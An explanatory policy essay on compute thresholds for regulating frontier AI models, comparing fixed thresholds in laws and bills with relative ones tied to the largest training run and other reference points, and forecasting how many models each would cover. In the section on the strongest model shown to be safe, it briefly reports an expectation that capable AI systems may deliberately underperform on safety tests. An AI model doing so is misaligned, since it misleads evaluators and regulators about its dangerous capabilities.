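# Defining covered AI models by their distance from the largest training run

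## Why tie a compute threshold to the largest training run

A compute threshold is a line in a law or agreement that sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of models above the line, called covered models, have duties such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous capabilities. Almost every such rule so far uses a fixed threshold, a number that stays the same until someone changes it. The alternative is a relative threshold, which a regulator calculates from the most advanced models of the time, so it changes as they do. For example, a rule might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run to date.

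### Counting the size of a training run

These models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During a training run, computers pass data through the model, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the parameters so that its next predictions are slightly better. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of steps measures the run's size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in operations per second would then be the car's speed.

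One way to estimate a training run's total compute is from the hardware it uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips running at full capacity for half a year. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate has to allow for idle capacity.

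The other method, which Heim and Koessler prefer, starts from the model's design. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 x 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold in most American laws and bills.

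With numbers this large, people in the field compare runs by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

### Compute as a first filter

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow. FLOP don't measure either, so the case for counting them rests on a chain of correlations. Experiments have found that a model's error in predicting data falls in a regular way as training computation increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, both because more people rely on them and because people can misuse them for more things.

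Each of these relationships is only approximate. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that performance rose well above chance at around 2 x 10^22 FLOP. The researcher Sara Hooker has questioned whether compute tracks risk well enough to base regulation on it. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" but defend its use on practical grounds.

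Probably the strongest of these reasons is that a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, when a regulator can still ask for better security around the model. Test results and user numbers come too late for that. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, and has a strong commercial reason to budget carefully for a run that may occupy tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company can see how much computing a customer has bought without seeing the customer's data or code. The figure is also hard to game, because cutting the computation while using the same algorithms makes the model worse, whereas a developer might tune a model to score just under a benchmark limit and lose little by it.

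Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price. A threshold at that level leaves out universities and most start-ups without a separate exemption.

They conclude that compute should work as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They add that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold this way for online platforms, requiring risk assessments from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That figure is in a sense a relative threshold, because it represents a tenth of the EU's population and the European Commission must adjust it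 if the population changes by 5% or more.

### The fixed thresholds in laws and bills

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold to define a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states use a revenue test only to define the more heavily regulated category of "large frontier developer".

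A 2025 Senate bill also set its threshold at 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. So did the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. The *FRONTIER Act* requires developers that meet the compute threshold to publish a safety framework only if they also have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A further tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

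These texts differ most in who can move the number.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature |
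| 2025 Senate bill | 10^26 | Congress, by joint resolution, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, upward only |

Even where an official can change the threshold alone, nothing ensures that it is updated on time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU act allows for updates but contains no formula for them. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would grow about 32-fold in those two and a half years. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, but allows the Under Secretary only to raise it.

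Two newer federal proposals would attach heavier consequences to being covered. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, a day after Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that MONITOR would require a licence before the release of an advanced model, and that SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Their comparison gives no compute figure for either bill. The sponsors' earlier announcement of SAFE, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives none either, though in it Jacobs promises a bill "built to adapt as the technology changes". On Heim and Koessler's principle, duties this strict would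 justify a higher threshold than a duty to report would, and they also make it a more serious mistake to leave a poorly placed threshold unchanged.

### How a fixed number ages

The first problem with a fixed threshold is that training runs keep growing. The frontier growth rate, g, is the factor by which the largest run grows in a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of about 4 a year since 2010, and Ansari cites a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which is slightly faster. If g = 4, the largest run will exceed a threshold set at ten times its current size within 20 months. Other developers then cross the threshold too, and a category meant for a few exceptional models comes to include many.

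Cheaper hardware also brings more developers over a fixed threshold. The amount of computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from $70 million to about $7 million in seven years. Firms with a fraction of a leading laboratory's staff would then be subject to rules written for the leaders, and the regulator would have more developers to oversee.

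A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, and whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. A model that was dangerous at 10^26 FLOP does not become safe because larger ones exist, so someone who chose 10^26 as the point where danger begins should accept that more models will cross it. Raising the threshold requires a further reason. Experience may have shown that models of that size do little harm, society may have built defences against them, or the regulator may lack the staff to examine them all and prefer to concentrate on the most capable. Heim and Koessler accept all three kinds of reason.

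The second problem is that capable models appear below the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The rate of algorithmic progress, *a*, is the factor by which the required computation falls in a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, which makes *a* about 2.5. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 4 x 10^25 in a year and about 10^25 after 30 months. A developer using ordinary current methods can then build what the threshold was meant to catch while staying well below it, without cheating.

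These problems call for opposite corrections, so Heim and Koessler decline to say in general whether a threshold should rise or fall. A relative threshold addresses the first problem but worsens the second, because the threshold rises while the computation needed for any given ability falls. It is therefore a poor choice for a drafter who wants to keep every model above some absolute level of danger under supervision.

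Tying the threshold to the largest training run is meant to keep scrutiny on models that can do things no earlier model could. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the best argument for focusing on these models. New abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models and reach cheaper ones later. If regulators and developers study the abilities when they first appear, they have some time to develop safety practices and, where necessary, defences before the abilities spread. How much time they have depends on how fast algorithms improve.

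### What a deadlock does to the number in a treaty

An outdated threshold is usually harder to change in a treaty than in a statute, which a legislature can amend. Drafters often put technical figures in an annex so that governments can revise them without ratifying the whole treaty again, but a revision still requires consensus or a large majority. The 2025 Senate bill creates a similar obstacle domestically, since an expert department could propose a new definition and Congress could leave it unapproved indefinitely.

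When the parties cannot agree on a new threshold, the old one stays in force, so governments that benefit from an outdated threshold can keep it by withholding consent. If training runs have grown and many more models now exceed the threshold, a government that wants tight control has no reason to help raise it. A government also has no reason to help lower the threshold if better algorithms have let its companies build powerful models that fall below it.

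With a formula, the threshold can keep up with the frontier even if the parties fail to agree on a new number. They agree once on how to calculate it, and an agreed body recalculates it as the frontier moves, without a vote. The formula applies unless they negotiate a different number. Governments may also find a formula easier to accept at the outset, when none of them can be sure whom it will favour later. However, a formula gives the parties a new reason for disputes, because they have to establish the size of the largest run. Its developer may prefer to keep that secret, and Ansari notes that the existing arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that companies report about themselves.

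The formula itself is short. Call the run from which the parties measure the reference run, here the largest to date, and call its size R. Divide R by a chosen number k, the distance factor, to get the threshold:

threshold = R / k

If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and k = 10, the threshold is 10^26, and the rule covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest. When the largest run grows fivefold, to 5 x 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 x 10^26. At g = 4, that growth takes about 14 months. A run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP would produce a covered model at the start of that period but not at the end, whereas a threshold fixed at 10^26 would cover the model throughout.

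## Choosing what to measure from

The formula threshold = R / k needs a value for R. The largest training run is the simplest choice, but laws, voluntary codes and research papers contain at least five others, each of which would cover a different set of developers. Some of these compare models by what they can do and include no FLOP figure, so a drafter who uses one must either give up the compute count or convert between capability and compute.

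*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that regulation may cover a model's development as well as its release, so a developer should be able to tell whether a planned model falls under the rule before building it. The paper suggests that a definition could rely on the inputs to training, such as data, algorithms and compute. The drafter of a relative threshold must also ask whose figures the calculation depends on, and whether a single company or government could change the threshold alone.

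### The largest run to date

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) outlines a rule of this type and forecasts how many models it would cover. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator identifies the largest model in existence. Any model trained during that period carries extra reporting or transparency duties if it is within one order of magnitude of that model or exceeds it.

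Holding R fixed for three months lets developers plan around a known threshold. Suppose the largest run on 1 January is 10^27 FLOP and k = 10. The threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP until the end of March, even if a company finishes a run of 5 x 10^27 in February. On 1 April it rises to 5 x 10^26. A developer that plans to complete a run of 2 x 10^26 by March knows in January that it will produce a covered model. Because large runs can take months, the rule should also state whether the threshold at the start or the end of training applies. If developers must notify the regulator before training, the threshold at the start has to apply.

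To use this reference point, a developer needs only R and the size of its own run, which it already knows. The distance factor also has a plain meaning that legislators and diplomats can debate.

The drawback is that the threshold depends on one run. If the leader trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27 at the next update, and developers whose runs fall between 10^26 and 10^27 are no longer covered, even though their models are as capable as before. A false or mistaken report by the leader would have the same effect. So would a huge run that produced a poor model, since the formula counts computation regardless of the result.

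### The top few models, or a percentile

A threshold based on a ranking is less sensitive to a single very large run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the preferred way to select frontier models was to take those that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. A regulator could similarly use the tenth-largest run as the threshold, with no distance factor. Suppose the ten largest runs range from 10^27 FLOP down to 10^26, and the ninth is 1.2 x 10^26. A new run of 10^28 would push the smallest off the list and raise the threshold to 1.2 x 10^26. With the largest run as the reference and k = 10, the same new run would multiply the threshold by ten.

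A company that released five versions of its best model could fill half of a ten-model list and push smaller rivals out, so the regulator would have to count related versions as one entry. The list would also cover ten models no matter how far apart they are. If fifteen companies each train a nearly identical model, the list leaves out five of them, and if only three companies are near the frontier, it includes seven models that are far from it.

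*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends setting the threshold at a percentile. A fixed cut-off works for birth weight, which follows a stable bell curve. The compute behind AI models has a heavily skewed distribution that shifts quickly, so a fixed number is likely to end up in the wrong place. Hooker points to government thresholds that adjust automatically. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, and the US government updates the dollar limit for exempt consumer credit each year using a price index.

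The poverty line is also a useful comparison because it is based on median income, which does not move when one person makes a fortune. A threshold based on the largest training run moves with every new record. The median of all AI models would be far too low for a frontier threshold, but the tenth place in a ranking, or the 95th percentile, has some of the median's stability.

Hooker proposes that regulators focus their audits on the top 5 to 10 percent of models. They would use annual reports to rank models by an index of several measures. Compute could be one of these, but she does not want it to be the only one, because small models often beat larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. The index might combine a measure of general quality with tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and governments could change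 the mix as their concerns change. Regulators could also rank specialised models separately, since some, such as biological models, use far less compute than language models.

Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker headed at the time, based a 2024 policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on the essay. The paper similarly suggests focusing on models that score in the upper percentiles on a set of benchmarks for capability, safety or risk. It also suggests updating the benchmarks regularly and using separate categories for different types of model. Policymakers would then have less need to keep revising a fixed number.

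Hooker expects a percentile to guarantee regulators a predictable number of models each year, including models already in use, which would help new safety institutes build expertise. But a percentile guarantees only a share of the models ranked. The top 5 to 10 percent is two to four models out of 40, but 20 to 40 out of 400, so the number depends on which small models the regulator decides to count. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gives this as a reason to prefer a top-ten list, which is reliable as long as the data include the leading models. The database behind that study included models for reasons such as 1,000 academic citations or a million monthly users, and many of them were far from the frontier. Adding a hundred small models to such a database would add five models to the top 5 percent and lower the threshold, even if the largest models stayed the same.

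Timing is also a problem. A regulator can rank a year's models only after the year ends, and a developer cannot know before training how its model will score on the index. Using the previous year's cut-off would spare the regulator the wait, but developers still could not know before training whether their models would be covered.

### A lag of about a year

Two definitions measure distance from the frontier in time. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on safety, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. On 1 December 2026, for example, the definition would cover every general-purpose model that outperforms the strongest model in wide use by 1 December 2025. The Forum uses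 the definition for its membership, and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check leading AI companies. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best performance to date by a year or less across a wide range of benchmarks. A system includes the software around a model, such as the tools it can use. They prefer performance to compute or spending because it is more directly connected to risk, but they accept that indirect measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

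The Forum's version would have an advantage in a treaty because its reference model has been on the market for a year. Outsiders have had time to test the model, and nobody has to reveal a secret to establish the threshold. If one company makes a sudden leap, the threshold moves only after the new model has been in wide use for 12 months, and a model kept for internal use does not move it at all. Brundage and colleagues measure from the state of the art, which could include an internal model that outsiders have never seen.

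A lag in performance can be converted into a distance factor. If the largest run grows fourfold a year (g = 4), last year's largest run was a quarter the size of today's. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 a year (a = 2.5), a developer using current methods can match last year's best model with a tenth of the computation used in today's largest run. At those rates, a one-year lag corresponds to k = g x a = 10.

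The correspondence no longer holds when the pace of progress changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope, and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. If g fell to 1.5 and a to 1.2, for example, a one-year lag would correspond to k = 1.8, and a developer with half the leader's compute would usually fall outside the rule. If progress stopped completely, models would be as powerful as before, but the Forum's definition would cover none of them, because none would outperform the best of the previous year. The same thing could happen while models were still improving if the leading ones reached the maximum score on the chosen benchmarks, which could then no longer distinguish them. With a fixed k and the largest run as the reference, the band keeps its width whether or not the frontier moves.

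Either definition also makes it hard for a developer to know before training whether its model will be a frontier model. Scaling laws predict a model's overall error well, but Anderljung and colleagues caution that this error is an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks. A company planning a run as large as the leader's can safely assume that it will produce a frontier model, but one planning a run a tenth of that size cannot be sure whether it will.

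### Parity with the most advanced models

The EU AI Act's fixed number rests on a relative definition. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that exceeding the figure is sufficient for classification but not necessary. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on seven criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

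Read literally, the definition covers only models that match the best one, so the second-best drops out once the best pulls ahead. The plural "models" suggests a group, but the definition specifies neither the group's size nor how far its members may trail the best model. Heim and Koessler observe that, on one interpretation of the Act, the Commission would have to update the compute figure as the frontier moves. If it left the figure at 10^25 while the largest run grew to 10^27, the presumption would cover models trained with a hundredth of the largest run's compute, while the definition would cover only models that match the leader. Providers would probably follow the presumption, since they can calculate in advance whether it applies.

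The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, use almost the same wording. They apply to highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The companies promised, among other things, to set out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Vague wording does less harm in a voluntary promise, where each company decides for itself whether its model qualifies, than in a binding rule, where a company just behind the leader would have a strong incentive to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones.

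Anderljung and colleagues quote a more workable version by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. It covers models that approach or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. An average is harder for one company to move than a maximum, and the second condition means regulators don't have to examine near-copies of models they already understand. A drafter would still need to decide how many models to include in the average and how close to it a model must be to be covered.

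A parity test can also use a fixed reference. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As algorithms improved, smaller and smaller runs would have met this second test. A compute threshold alone would miss those runs, and a rising threshold would miss more of them. Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation. Legislators replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, and the governor vetoed the final bill.

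### The best open-weight model

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Open-weight models are another natural reference point, since keeping a closed model from someone achieves little if that person can download an equally good one.

The Biden administration used this reasoning in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls from January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, the framework required a licence to send the parameters of a closed model abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models could be exempt too. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's summary, explains that the controls did not apply to any model trained with fewer operations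 than the most advanced published model. The threshold for closed models was therefore the higher of two numbers:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

If that open-weight model had taken 5 x 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would have been 10^26. If a company had then published a more advanced model trained with 4 x 10^26, every closed model between 10^26 and 4 x 10^26 would have become exempt without a decision by any official. A related test for additional training on an open-weight model also used the higher of a fixed figure, 2.5 x 10^25 operations, and a moving one, 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

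The exemption was meant for closed models that were no better than open ones, but it compared computation, not performance. A closed model whose training took more computation than either figure in the formula needed a licence even if it performed worse than the best open one, and a model that used less was exempt even if it performed better. The "most advanced" open-weight model also might not be the largest. If it was very efficient and had a small training run, the threshold would stay at 10^26.

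Companies could use government guidance and technical opinions to decide for themselves whether the exemption applied. They could also ask the Commerce Department's export control bureau to classify the model, according to the National Law Review version of the ArentFox Schiff summary. They had little occasion to do either, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the framework as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

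Measuring from an open-weight model relies less on secret information than measuring from the largest run, because regulators can inspect the model. Its published parameters reveal its size, although estimating the computation also requires the publisher to disclose how much data it used. But any company able to train a large model can raise the threshold by publishing it. If newer algorithms let a company train this year's closed model with less computation than last year's, it could publish last year's model to free the closed one from the controls. A foreign government could pay a laboratory in its own country to publish a model for the same purpose. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, the threshold would stop moving.

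The reasoning also suits export controls better than safety testing. An open model that can help an attacker does not make a closed model with the same ability harmless, and the closed one may have other dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, combined the two ideas more carefully by recommending that the government encourage audits of certain closed models, and require them where appropriate, especially for models more capable than advanced open-weight ones. The audits were meant to show what open-weight models might soon be able to do.

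This assumes that somebody has examined the open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the US government's voluntary pre-release reviews exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them. With such an exemption, a threshold that followed the best open-weight model would be set by a model that the government had not reviewed.

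### The strongest model shown to be safe

A model's position in a ranking is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues discuss basing the definition on dangerous capabilities instead. The regulator would identify the most capable general model that evaluators have shown to lack seriously dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Models expected to perform worse should lack those capabilities too, so the rule would apply only to models expected to perform better.

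This line would rise quickly as evaluators cleared new models, and regulators would concentrate on a shrinking group of models they knew least about. Unlike lines measured from the other moving reference points, it would also stop rising when models became dangerous. If every new frontier model failed the tests, the reference would remain the last model to pass, however large later training runs became.

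Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless see serious problems with it. Many features of a model's development could affect whether it is dangerous, and nobody can tell in advance which ones matter. Suppose model A is known to be safe and used more compute and more data than model B. B may still use a more efficient algorithm or better data, so any difference from A could make it risky. The regulator would have to separate trivial differences from dangerous ones, using information that companies guard closely and that is hard to interpret. They conclude that predicting whether a new model will outperform a known-safe one is "far from straightforward".

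The method also assumes that danger increases with general ability. Suppose model C fails a test because it gives useful advice on making a pathogen. A later model, D, is more capable overall but passes because its developer removed biology papers from the training data. D becomes the new reference, and C would be exempt despite having failed, because it performs worse than D.

Tests may also miss abilities that a model has. Brundage and colleagues expect AI systems to become more likely to perform badly on purpose as they become more capable. A false pass would be especially serious here because it would exempt every weaker model as well as the one that passed. Anderljung and colleagues do not settle on a definition. The simplest they consider is a fixed number of FLOP, perhaps with a formula that lowers it as algorithms improve.

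### The six reference points compared

| Reference point | Can a developer know before training? | Who must disclose what | Can one actor move the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run to date | Yes, once the regulator publishes R | The leading developer: the size of its largest run | Yes, the leader, at the next update |
| Top ten by compute, or a percentile | Yes for a list by compute; no for a percentile on a performance index | For a list, the leading developers: run sizes. For a percentile, all developers: run sizes or test scores | Only slightly, if related versions count as one model |
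| One-year lag in performance | Only by estimate | Developers of new models: test scores. The Forum's reference model is already public | Yes, but under the Forum's definition only after a year of wide use |
| Parity with the most advanced models | Only by estimate, though the EU's presumption gives a firm number | The leading developers: test scores. Under the EU presumption, each provider: its training compute | Yes, the leader, once its model's abilities are on record |
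| Best open-weight model | Yes, if the publisher has stated its training compute | The publisher: training compute | Yes, anyone who publishes a more advanced model with a larger training run |
| Strongest model shown to be safe | Rarely | Developers of the reference model and the new model: test results, data and methods | Yes, the body that declares a model safe |

For duties that begin before training, drafters can choose among the three reference points that use compute: the largest run, a list of the largest runs, and the best open-weight model. The open-weight model is the easiest for an outsider to manipulate. A list is the hardest, but it requires honest figures from many companies, some in countries that may not want to supply that information. The largest run is the most practical starting point because it requires only one figure from one company. Drafters can reduce sudden jumps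 in this reference point, for example by measuring from the third-largest developer instead.

Definitions based on performance fit duties that begin at release, when test results exist. They can also catch a small but very capable model that a compute threshold misses. A drafter can use both, as the EU does, using compute to decide who must notify the regulator and performance to bring in exceptions.

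### What experts think of compute thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence of expert opinion in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to take part in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

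The statement that some thresholds should use training compute had the widest spread of answers in the survey and an average score of 0.28. Respondents were more favourable to using compute to identify models that need further scrutiny (0.68), and they clearly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Respondents in the private sector tended to oppose using compute even as a first filter, averaging -0.17 against 0.79 for everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of those who gave their sector, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

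None of the 98 statements covered whether a threshold should follow the frontier by formula, or which model it should follow. The closest was that thresholds should be "future-proof", defined in the questionnaire as periodically updated in line with the state of the art. It scored 1.47, one of the highest results, but a committee that chose a new number every year would satisfy it as well as a formula would. Another statement was that compute thresholds should be based on the computation used to train existing models, but a legislature could do that once and never revise the number.

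The statement with the strongest support, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold. With a relative threshold, they would have to check R as well as the model's training compute.

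## Setting the width of the band and predicting how many models it covers

If the largest run took 5 x 10^26 FLOP, a distance factor of k = 3.2 puts the threshold at about 1.6 x 10^26 FLOP, k = 10 puts it at 5 x 10^25, and k = 32 puts it at about 1.6 x 10^25. These bands are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude wide, respectively.

To choose the width of the band, a legislator needs to know how many models each option would cover. Kumar and Manning forecast that number for both fixed and relative thresholds. They warn that a government that underestimates the number may have too few staff to apply its rules, or may burden more developers than it intended.

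### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning used data on AI models and their training computation from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. From the figures for 2017 to 2023, they calculated how developers had divided each year's training computation among models of different sizes, measured relative to the largest model. They then projected the total training computation developers would use in each year to 2028 and divided it among the size categories according to the earlier pattern.

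The last step is to convert computation into a number of models. If one category receives 10^27 FLOP in a year and a typical model in it takes 10^26, the category contains ten models. Because the inputs are uncertain, Kumar and Manning ran 1,000 simulations with different input values. They report the median result and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

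For a band of one order of magnitude, the median is 14 to 16 new models in every year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A band of half an order of magnitude takes in 6 to 8 new models a year, and a band of one and a half takes in 20 to 24. Each additional half order of magnitude therefore adds about seven models, and a simple rule fits all three medians:

new models per year = 15 x log10(k)

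Here log10(k) is the width of the band in orders of magnitude. The rule probably fails for much wider bands, because there are so many small models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above 10^23 FLOP at at least 324, when the largest training run used over a thousand times that much compute.

The same simulations produce much larger numbers for fixed thresholds. By the end of 2028, the median is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). These totals include every model released up to that date, whereas the figure of 15 for the relative threshold counts only new models in a single year. Comparing 81 with 15 would therefore exaggerate how much a relative threshold would reduce the regulator's work. The median for the 10^26 threshold rises by about 34 during 2028, which is a little over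 twice as many new models as the relative threshold covers.

That ratio is getting worse for the fixed threshold. The median number of models it covers rises by about 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, while the relative threshold covers about 15 in both years.

### Does a model stay covered once the frontier has passed it?

A running total of covered models suits a fixed threshold, but a relative threshold can rise past a model it used to cover. The law has to state whether the developer must still report incidents and protect the model from theft once it is no longer covered.

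Kumar and Manning's sample rule, with its quarterly updates, settles which models enter the category, but a drafter must also decide when they leave. The choice has a large effect on how many models a regulator supervises:

| Width of band | k | New models a year (median) | Models covered at any time, if coverage lapses | Models covered by the end of 2028, if coverage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
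| Half an order of magnitude | 3.2 | 6–8 | about 3 | about 28 |
| One order | 10 | 14–16 | about 12 | about 60 |
| One and a half orders | 32 | 20–24 | about 27 | about 88 |

The last column is the sum of four years of medians, starting in 2025. The column for lapsing coverage is based on the assumptions that g = 4 and that models are spread evenly across the band on a logarithmic scale. With k = 10, a model as large as the record stays covered for 20 months and one near the bottom stays covered for a few weeks, so the average is about ten months. With 15 new models a year, each covered for ten months on average, about 12 are covered at any one time.

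If models stay covered once they qualify, a relative threshold with k = 10 covers about 60 models by the end of 2028, not far below the 81 for a fixed threshold of 10^26. Most of the reduction in the regulator's workload comes from letting coverage lapse.

Letting coverage lapse has serious drawbacks. A model may have more users when the frontier passes it than it had at release, and a developer that expects its duties to end in six months has a reason to delay an audit until then. Lasting coverage avoids both problems, but it treats identical models differently. If the threshold rose from 10^26 to 4 x 10^26 FLOP in a year, a model trained with 3 x 10^26 FLOP at the start of the year would carry duties indefinitely, while an identical model that a rival trained at the end would carry none. Kumar and Manning observe that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether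 risk comes from a model's absolute abilities or from its position relative to other models, and the same consideration applies to whether coverage should lapse.

A drafter can decide separately for each duty whether it ends when larger training runs leave a model outside the band. Developers notify the regulator and complete pre-release testing only once per model, so it matters little whether coverage lapses for these duties. It matters more for security, because a thief can copy a model's parameters for as long as the developer stores them. A law could keep the security duty in force until the developer deletes the model, require incident reports for as long as the developer offers the model to users, and let only the more expensive duties, such as a yearly audit, end when the model leaves the band.

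### Why the forecast stays flat

The steady 14 to 16 models a year looks like a discovery about the AI industry, but it follows largely from the way Kumar and Manning set up the calculation. A simplified version shows why. Let T be all the computation that developers spend on training in a year, and let s be the largest run's share of it, so that the largest run takes s x T. Suppose that 90% of the total goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest run. A typical model in that band lies halfway down it on a logarithmic scale, at 0.316 times the size of the largest. The number of models is the computation in the band divided by the size of a typical model:

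number of models = (0.9 x T) / (0.316 x s x T) = 0.9 / (0.316 x s)

Because T cancels out, the formula gives the same number of models even if training computation doubles or grows a hundredfold. The number depends only on the largest run's share. A share of 5% gives about 57 models, and a share of 50% gives about 6.

Kumar and Manning's median of about 15 models corresponds to the largest run using 19% of all training computation, and their 90% interval of 6 to 35 corresponds to shares of roughly 47% and 8%. Epoch AI provides some support for the middle of that range. In its central scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much computation as the largest one, which gives a share of 20% and a count of 14 models.

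The predicted number of models also depends on the assumed size of a typical model. If models cluster near the bottom of the band, so that a typical one is a quarter the size of the largest, a 20% share gives 18 models.

Under the formula, an increase in s from 10% to 40% would reduce the number of models from 28 to 7. The value of s would rise if a few companies came to control more of the world's computing and concentrated it in bigger runs. If many companies instead built clusters of similar size, s would fall and the band would cover more models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined, and a smaller share a year earlier. These estimates do not give the share of a single run, but they do point towards more concentration.

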